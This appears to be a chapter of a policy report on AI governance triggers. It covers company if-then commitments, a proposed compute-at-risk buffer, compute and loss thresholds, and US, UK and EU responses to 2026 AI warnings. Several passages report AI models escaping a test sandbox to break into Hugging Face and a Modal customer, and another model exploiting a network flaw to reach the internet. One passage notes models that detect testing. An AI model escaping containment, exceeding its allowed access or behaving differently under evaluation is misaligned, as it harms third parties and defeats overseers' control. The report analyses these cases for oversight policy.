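A response agreed in advance may turn out to be the wrong one. The adviser who suggested storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 was in effect proposing a trigger. But someone would have had to decide beforehand how many cases counted as a clear sign of an outbreak, and a widespread but mild outbreak might also have met that condition.

### If-then commitments

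AI companies adopted triggers before most governments did. They made if-then commitments, which are promises to add specified safeguards if a model shows a specified ability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that these commitments settle who will act and how, without requiring anyone to predict when. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a typical condition, which is that a model could help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. To test for this, a company might ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

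Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning the company sees or expects as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

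At the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- record all critical work on AI development, and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems;
- carry out ambitious research on security;
- check systematically whether its models' aims match its own, by studying their internal workings and by trying to make them misbehave;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them;
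- describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders review.

Anthropic completed one version of the fourth item on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had built an automated system to attack its safeguards against biological weapons and compared the results with what paid outsiders had found between April and September. All five steps could be useful, but none obliges the company to slow down.

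### When the threshold comes close

Anthropic's policy used to require the company to stop training any model that reached a particular threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A company that expects commercial temptation has the same reason to commit itself in advance.

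The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic will no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one that is as good or better. The company's reason was that a promise made alone does little good if competitors keep going. Like the exception OpenAI made in 2025, this protects a company from being the only one to hold back. But leading developers are often only months apart, so such an exception would excuse almost everyone except the company in front.

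In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly, and for the earlier versions, which led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and shaped laws in California and New York. But thezvi also argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and in a follow-up calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

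Within months, in August 2026, Anthropic updated the wording of its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The report estimates that the company's progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. A revised threshold can be stricter than the old one, so the timing alone does not show that Anthropic changed the AI research threshold to avoid crossing it. The timing is still a reason to require someone outside the company to approve such changes.

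METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the line by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports the result in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). By October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

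On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The company deserves some credit for not waiting for clearer data, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. But the range from 1.3 to 3 leaves a lot of room for judgement about whether progress has doubled, and Anthropic made that judgement itself. It also redacted much of METR's evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

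Anthropic's response was also vague, saying that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It has since postponed the initial training of its next advanced model, but none of the five steps required that. The policy's most demanding measures remain recommendations for the whole industry, and Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Governments could fix part of this by checking and enforcing companies' commitments. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish substantially different thresholds, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one, and that disagreement over this can itself block action.

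### How banks prepare for a boom

Bank regulators have already tried a rule that tightens during booms. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulators around the world, added a countercyclical buffer to the capital banks must hold. A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before its depositors lose anything. Regulators raise the buffer when lending grows too fast, and lower it in a slump so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

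The reference indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. Regulators divide all lending to households and businesses by national income and see how far the ratio has risen above its long-run trend. The suggested capital buffer is zero if the gap is below 2 percentage points, and rises in a straight line to a maximum of 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. For example, if lending is 156 percent of national income and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital.

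Regulators do not have to follow the suggestion, and many did not use the buffer at all. When the pandemic struck in early 2020, about a dozen authorities had a buffer above zero, nearly all in Europe, with Hong Kong the main exception. Sweden and Norway had reached the maximum of 2.5 percent, while Britain was at 1 percent. Several authorities cut their buffers within weeks, and Britain and Sweden went to zero. The United States has never raised its buffer above zero. The Federal Reserve's board voted four to one in March 2019 to leave it there.

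Lending in the United States was below its trend for most of the 2010s, so the indicator gave the Federal Reserve no reason to raise its capital buffer above zero, and political pressure alone does not explain why it didn't. But British lending was also well below trend in 2017, and the Bank of England raised its buffer anyway. The difference came from officials' judgement, which a trigger is supposed to make less important. The American record is some evidence that a discretionary buffer can go unused through a long expansion, but the British record suggests that a strict formula would sometimes have stopped a cautious regulator from acting.

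### A buffer for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the idea to frontier AI. Macro-prudential rules deal with risks that build up across a whole industry, which a regulator might miss by examining one company at a time. Mehta's system would start as a voluntary pilot and cover the models that companies use internally, which are often their strongest and least regulated.

Mehta scores each model by its compute at risk:

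compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry so far. Regulators also count the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and score how reliably it behaves well under pressure.

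Mehta's example is a hypothetical Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The model has many tools and can work on long tasks, so its autonomy is 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. The best estimate of its compute at risk is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta instead uses the top of each range, which gives 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10^25. This discourages secrecy, because a company that discloses less has wider ranges and therefore a higher score.

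The testing hours also need adjusting. An hour counts for less if the tester works for the company or has limited access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

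Model X enters the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. That tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a reliability score of 0.75, but Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62. The company must therefore isolate it from most of the network, cut its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for more independent testing.

Mehta attributes Model X's place in the top tier to the company's partial disclosure about tools, but the uncertainty about reach is enough by itself to put it there. Even if autonomy were known to be exactly 0.70, a reach of 0.25 would still give a score of 5.25 × 10^25. The government institute would need 1,030 hours to make up the missing 412 weighted hours with its present access, or 412 hours with full access. Companies that gave official testers better access would therefore leave the strict tier sooner, which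 seems a sensible incentive.

The counterpart of the banking buffer is a "Capability Surge Index", which measures how fast the total compute at risk of the leading laboratories is growing. It adds two faster signals: models that cross declared danger thresholds, and the slope of scores on standard tests of AI agents. When the index rises, the regulator has to decide publicly whether to tighten everyone's requirements. As an invented example, suppose growth in the total rises from its usual 10 percent a quarter to 30 percent. The regulator might raise the testing requirement from 1,000 to 1,500 hours, and Model X would be 912 hours short instead of 412, although nobody had changed the model. When progress slowed, the requirement would come down again. Mehta hopes that companies and politicians will tolerate a rule that visibly relaxes.

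The formula has a flaw that would matter most in a boom. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced system in the industry. If a rival connected its model to twice as many systems as the previous record holder, Model X's relative reach would halve and its cautious score would fall to 3.2 × 10^25. Model X would leave the strictest tier, though it would be just as dangerous as before. If every company doubled its models' reach at once, the total would not change. The index would then mostly track computing power, and the regulator would have to rely on its two faster signals.

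Most of the inputs are also hard to measure. Companies know how much computing power they use but usually keep it secret. Nobody has an agreed scale for autonomy or reach, and Mehta describes the weights for access as placeholders. A reliability score is suspect if the model can detect that it is being tested. Mehta also wants the regulator to track links between laboratories, such as shared data or tools that could spread one weakness to several models, but admits that nobody can measure these yet. Banks took decades to build the reporting systems behind their figures, and still learned to choose favourable assumptions when calculating how risky their assets were. Bank regulators responded by requiring the result of a bank's own calculation to be at least 72.5 percent of the result of the standard one. Mehta wants a similar check on companies' scores.

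Mehta concedes several other differences. AI companies have no balance sheet of abilities for an auditor to check, and outsiders cannot see from a market price that a model has become riskier. AI advances over weeks or quarters, while bank regulators usually give a year's notice before a higher buffer takes effect. When bank buffers fail, a central bank can lend to the banks, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous model that has spread. The scores could give false reassurance as long as most inputs are guesses. Mehta proposes a pilot to find out which inputs can be measured, and the pilot is worth trying even if regulators never adopt the buffer.

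### When a trigger misses its target

The simplest trigger in existing law is computing power, such as the threshold of 10^26 training operations in the three state laws. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer operations, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If the model in the official's file had used 8 × 10^25 operations, its developer would not have to report it to any of the three states as a frontier model, even if it later caused a billion dollars of damage.

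One reader replied to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above the line. The post itself raises the wider problem that several proposed international agreements rely on inspectors watching the largest computing clusters. Those inspectors will miss a good deal if a leading model no longer needs such a cluster.

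Anthropic wants a lower training-compute threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish said that the company had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's law, and that since June it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. A company is fairly believable when it asks for a rule that would bind it more tightly. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had kept the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, though Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures.

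The European Union already uses 10^25 as its main threshold for the most capable models. Lowering the American threshold tenfold to match would help for about two years, assuming better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year.

Thresholds based on training cost also go out of date. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its leading system. They would let an agency define a frontier model, because it can update the definition faster than a legislature can. This gives unelected officials a lot of influence over a major industry, but Winter and Bullock consider the tradeoff worthwhile if elected politicians supervise those officials.

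Computing power still has the advantage that a company knows the figure before training starts, whereas testers can measure a model's abilities only afterwards. It therefore makes more sense for deciding which models need testing than for deciding which to restrict.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends a different measure, pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of its training. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models below 0.8. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki wants the industry to agree on a first limit and on what companies must achieve before they go past it. This would in effect be an if-then commitment shared by all developers.

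In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data but doubts that loss alone can serve as a limit, because it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. The figures below, from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index of abilities that Anthropic uses.

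| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which scored 12 points higher on ability. The ability scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. Kaplan adds that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to rely more on the second, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its reward by any means.

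Whether a surge rule tightens at all could also depend on which measure it uses. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, while measures of ability have shown no equivalent acceleration. A rule based on loss would have tightened sharply this year, perhaps much more than one based on test scores.

Kaplan would combine four measures: tests of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI contributes to research, and reports from outside evaluators inside the company. A company would find it harder to get round four measures than one. But the more measures there are, the more often their results will conflict, and then someone has to use judgement again when the pressure is greatest.

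### Powers held in reserve

Because triggers are so hard to design, Winter and Bullock would rather have governments prepare to regulate than settle the rules now. Under this approach, which they call "radical optionality", governments would avoid most restrictions for now but build up the information, staff and legal authority to impose good ones quickly. That means compulsory reporting, outside audits, government testing, protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights, and salaries that attract experts. They also recommend flexible tools, including if-then rules.

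Winter and Bullock use "radical" to refer to spending. They argue that governments should be willing to spend almost any amount on a measure with even a 5 percent chance of helping when the stakes are as large as another industrial revolution. They would be much more careful about anything that slows innovation. One reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. They also want governments to start now, because hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years.

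Preparation also lowers the threshold for acting. If expert staff could improve a rule so that it averts half the harm instead of a tenth, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 25 percent to 5 percent, and the official could reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

Winter and Bullock's replies to their critics mostly concern governments that use new powers too eagerly. The two deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, because a government could turn these against companies it dislikes. During a boom, it seems at least as likely that a government would fail to use its powers. The Federal Reserve has had its buffer for years without using it, and Gerding's history of financial bubbles suggests that regulators often fail to use powers they already have. Reserved powers can also be withdrawn before anyone needs them. The Biden reporting rule never took effect, because the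 government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

Gaps in preparation can be just as serious. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government abilities, such as shutting down a model or getting access to a data centre, against a range of imagined crises. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so one missing ability could ruin the response. The team made the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 abilities, so this is more an illustration than a finding. But it suggests that a government should rehearse using its reserved powers, as well as pass laws that create them.

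Attaching a default to reserved powers can make regulators more likely to use them. Amodei's proposals of 30 November do this in part. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that the authorities could halt the training or release of a model above certain levels of ability if it lacked adequate safety assurances, even if they had not identified an immediate threat. They could also considerably extend the compulsory wait before a company uses a much stronger model to build further ones.

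If a default rule triggered delays on evidence like the official's, most of them would be false alarms. The automatic delay should therefore be short, and extending it should require a decision that someone has to defend in public. For the model in the official's file, the test result would trigger a 60-day delay, and the minister would have to give reasons for any extension.

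## How governments responded to the warnings of 2026

The United States had no automatic delay of this kind in 2026, when two serious warnings came within four months. In April Anthropic announced a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Both warnings came during a boom and before a national election, when Callander and Dagher would expect a government to do little.

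### Two warnings

Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos, could find thousands of flaws in software that much of the internet depends on. Defenders can use such a list to make repairs, but criminals can also use it to break in, so Anthropic restricted who could use the model. Mythos is a warning sign much like the one in the official's file, because the worry was about what people might do with it.

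Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute said at a conference in June that governments took the warnings seriously because defenders have long relied on attacks being slow, expensive and dependent on expertise, while some of the newest models need very little human help. He added that the institute's simulated networks may lack some of the defences of real ones.

The July incident removed part of that doubt. OpenAI was testing how well several models, including an unreleased prototype, could carry out attacks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to outside systems. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026), who works for the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI did not notice until days later, after Hugging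 Face had repelled the intrusion. The models also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

This warning shot is evidence that a model's success on a mock-up can carry over to real networks, and that a developer can lose track of its own test. It is much weaker evidence that a released model would attack a company unprompted, because OpenAI had told the models to attempt difficult attacks, and Branch says it had deliberately left off the safeguards meant to contain them.

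### How long each response took

The table lists the main American and British responses. Delays after Mythos are approximate. Delays after the Hugging Face breach run from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed it.

| Warning | Date | Response | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 2 June | Executive order on testing before release | 2 months | Voluntary scheme |
| Mythos | 4 June | House draft that led to the FRONTIER Act | 2 months | Bill |
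| Mythos | 12 June | Export controls halt two Anthropic models | Over 2 months | Binding, until 30 June |
| Mythos | 6 July | Illinois governor signs frontier AI law | 3 months | Binding, from January 2027 |
| Hugging Face | 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | 2 days | Bill |
| Hugging Face | 15 September | Letter from ten House members | 56 days | Statement |
| Hugging Face | 29 September | White House Accord | 70 days | Voluntary pledge |
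| Hugging Face | 30 September | Senate hearing | 71 days | Statement |
| Hugging Face | 10 November | American AI Security Act | 112 days | Bill |
| Hugging Face | 19 November | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | 121 days | Bill in draft |
| Hugging Face | 30 November | British call for an international agreement | 132 days | Statement |
| Hugging Face | 3 December | MONITOR Act | 135 days | Bill |

A government that acts after a warning may be acting for other reasons. Illinois, for example, might well have passed its law even if Anthropic had never announced Mythos.

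The White House is the clearest case of a change of mind. On 12 February it wrote to a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, died in the state senate. Less than four months later, President Trump signed the June order. It directs agencies to design a scheme in which developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, LawAI researcher Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to the Mythos announcement and finds it most noticeable among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing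 such risks.

The shift had limits. Two days after the order, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was still sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. But on 12 June the government did something far stricter than the order allowed for. Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of restrictions under US export control, and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

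The suspension fully counts as tightening, and it required no new law from Congress. It is less clear whether the suspension was about safety. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and the government was already in conflict with Anthropic, which it had banned from the Pentagon in February.

### From a bill in two days to a pledge in ten weeks

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow or shut down those systems. The Homeland Security Secretary could order the shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm" after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, as Stan (2026) reports in *US bill would let DHS shut down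 'rogue' AI models*. A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. To be covered, a system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator who offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If officials read the revenue condition literally, a new model could be exempt for its first year.

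The House draft of 4 June, published seven weeks before the breach became public, would have suited the breach better than Lieu and Moran's later bill in one respect. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require anyone to have suffered harm, unlike most of the categories in the state laws. The June draft's sponsors had spent longer thinking about incidents in general, whereas Lieu and Moran had two days to react to a particular event, which seems to have made their bill less accurate.

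Congress then did little for about six weeks. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced six days later, would ask a federal standards agency for guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 15 September seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders, calling the recent incidents "warning shots" and asking for legislation as soon as practicable. They also complained that OpenAI had taken roughly a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

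The letter reached the House shortly before a recess that would run through the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and he cancelled the last day of votes before the recess, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

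Fifteen days after that post, Trump signed the White House Accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and a White House task force later gave them until 31 December to choose the auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

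The Accord has deadlines but no penalty for missing them. At a Senate hearing the next day, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" pledge, saying that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Krishnan (2026) describes the hearing in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The hearing's chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, which put him at odds with much of his party. Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told senators that agents now do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The senators did not agree on a next step.

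A pledge can still change what companies do, especially when the President has endorsed it. But two weeks earlier, campaign groups had warned about relying on pledges. In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), they argued that transparency is not enough without binding federal standards. At a minimum, they asked for standards that the government sets and can enforce, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

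### Three federal bills

By early December, draft legislation included much of what the groups had asked for. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
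|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| How officials can block a model | Commerce Secretary can stop its release | Refuse the approval it needs before release | Suspend or restrict it |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Yes | No | No |
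| Stage reached | Discussion draft | Introduced 3 December | Earlier version introduced 23 July |

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. That would have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack, which the Kill Switch Act probably would not have. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants compulsory reviews by the National Security Agency, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a technology analyst who is cautious about new rules, raises the opposite worry, that the government can't hire enough people who understand the systems. Lorica is also wary of private testers, because rating agencies gave high grades to bad mortgage securities before 2008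 while being paid by the banks that sold them. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how ordinary products fail.

The disagreement over government and private testing is partly about timing. A government that starts hiring after a bill passes will have few testers for a year or more, while private testing organisations already exist. METR, for example, has access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. Private testing seems the better start, provided that officials choose the testers and can remove them, but testing for some dangers, such as help with weapons, requires people who can see classified material.

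The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". If officials read "imminent" as "more likely than not", they would have to allow the sale of a model with a 17 percent chance of being dangerous, even where tightening the rules would clearly do more good than harm. The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the company by requiring approval before release, so the same 17 percent doubt could hold the model back until testers were satisfied.

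A licence also has drawbacks, because most models it held back over results like this one would turn out to be safe, and a slow agency would delay all of them. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, refusing government testing is harder than the June order's wording implies, and a statute would at least give companies rules and rights of appeal.

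The SAFE AI Act is somewhere in between. It would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a separate emergency power for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

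Only the SAFE AI Act would let officials slow AI progress itself. The federal testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build frontier models. It could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Because CAISI could change the limits as evidence came in, the Act comes closer than any other bill to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

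It also has the same weakness, because someone has to measure the growth. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training system would count as self-improvement, and doubts that a ban could be enforced without a clear definition. Other proposals would require less. The revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only direct CAISI to track the trend, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Monitoring is the cheapest of these measures and could start first, and CAISI would need the data to set a sensible limit later.

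The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary its emergency power almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, they would start in January 2029. If AI's hacking abilities keep doubling every five months, as Fist and colleagues estimate, models would by then be about 12 times as capable at hacking as when he signed. Until then, officials could stop a model only with evidence of an immediate danger, which is the evidence least likely to arrive in time.

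The wait would give CAISI time to recruit evaluators and write standards, and companies time to comply. A rushed standard might be as poorly targeted as the Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident. But some duties need little preparation. Companies could start reporting incidents within weeks, and the Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security only 90 days to write its rules.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that line. The Act's heavier duties depend on how much a developer and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. Spending is probably a better guide than training operations, because a more efficient training method can bring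 a large company's models below the line without making the company any smaller.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would instead have the National Security Agency review models for up to 30 days, or 60 with an extension. To deploy a model, a developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could proceed without them. This protects developers from an agency that stalls, but an agency with too few staff would let models through by default.

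### Britain and Europe

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

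Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. The argument for this order is that British rules alone would do little about a model built in California or Hangzhou. But Britain could fix one of its own weaknesses without international agreement. A short statute could have required Anthropic to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute, at least if the model was to be sold in Britain.

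Of the three, only the European Union already had a law giving it general power over frontier models. The AI Office began to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Legislators had set that date in 2024, so the timing was coincidental. The Commission has since sent its first requests for information about such models, as Huxiu reported, and Punto Informatico described an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies have to answer, which takes some work, but an inquiry does not delay a release.

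Europe also loosened its timetable between the two warnings, agreeing in May to postpone the rules for high-risk uses. Bracy sees the result as a decision to keep the AI Act despite the amendments. That seems right for frontier models, and it meant officials in Brussels had someone to send questions to and the authority to do so, while American officials had to rely on what OpenAI chose to say.

### How much of it was binding

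Of the 12 responses in the table, three were statements, two were voluntary schemes or pledges, five were bills and two were binding. The binding ones were the June suspension, which lasted 18 days, and the Illinois law, which takes effect in January 2027. Both came after Mythos and before OpenAI's disclosure. None of the eight responses that followed the Hugging Face breach was binding by early December, although the European requests for information are a third binding step, taken under an older law. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

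The number of government responses depends on which measures are counted. The November rule on renting advanced chips is binding, but it targets Chinese companies and has little to do with either warning. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after a trade association asked on 7 May for a veto. Colorado moved in the opposite direction a week later, replacing its 2024 AI law with one based on notices to the public. The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version removes many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

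Companies meanwhile tightened some safeguards themselves. Lorica recounts that in September another internal OpenAI model exploited a mistake in the company's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards. This was sensible, but it came after a second escape in about two months, and no outsider was responsible for checking whether the first repair had worked.

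Four and a half months is a short time to pass a law, so the lack of a federal law by December is weak evidence that Congress will never pass one. Any bill not passed by 3 January has to start again in the new Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain.

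### What explains the response

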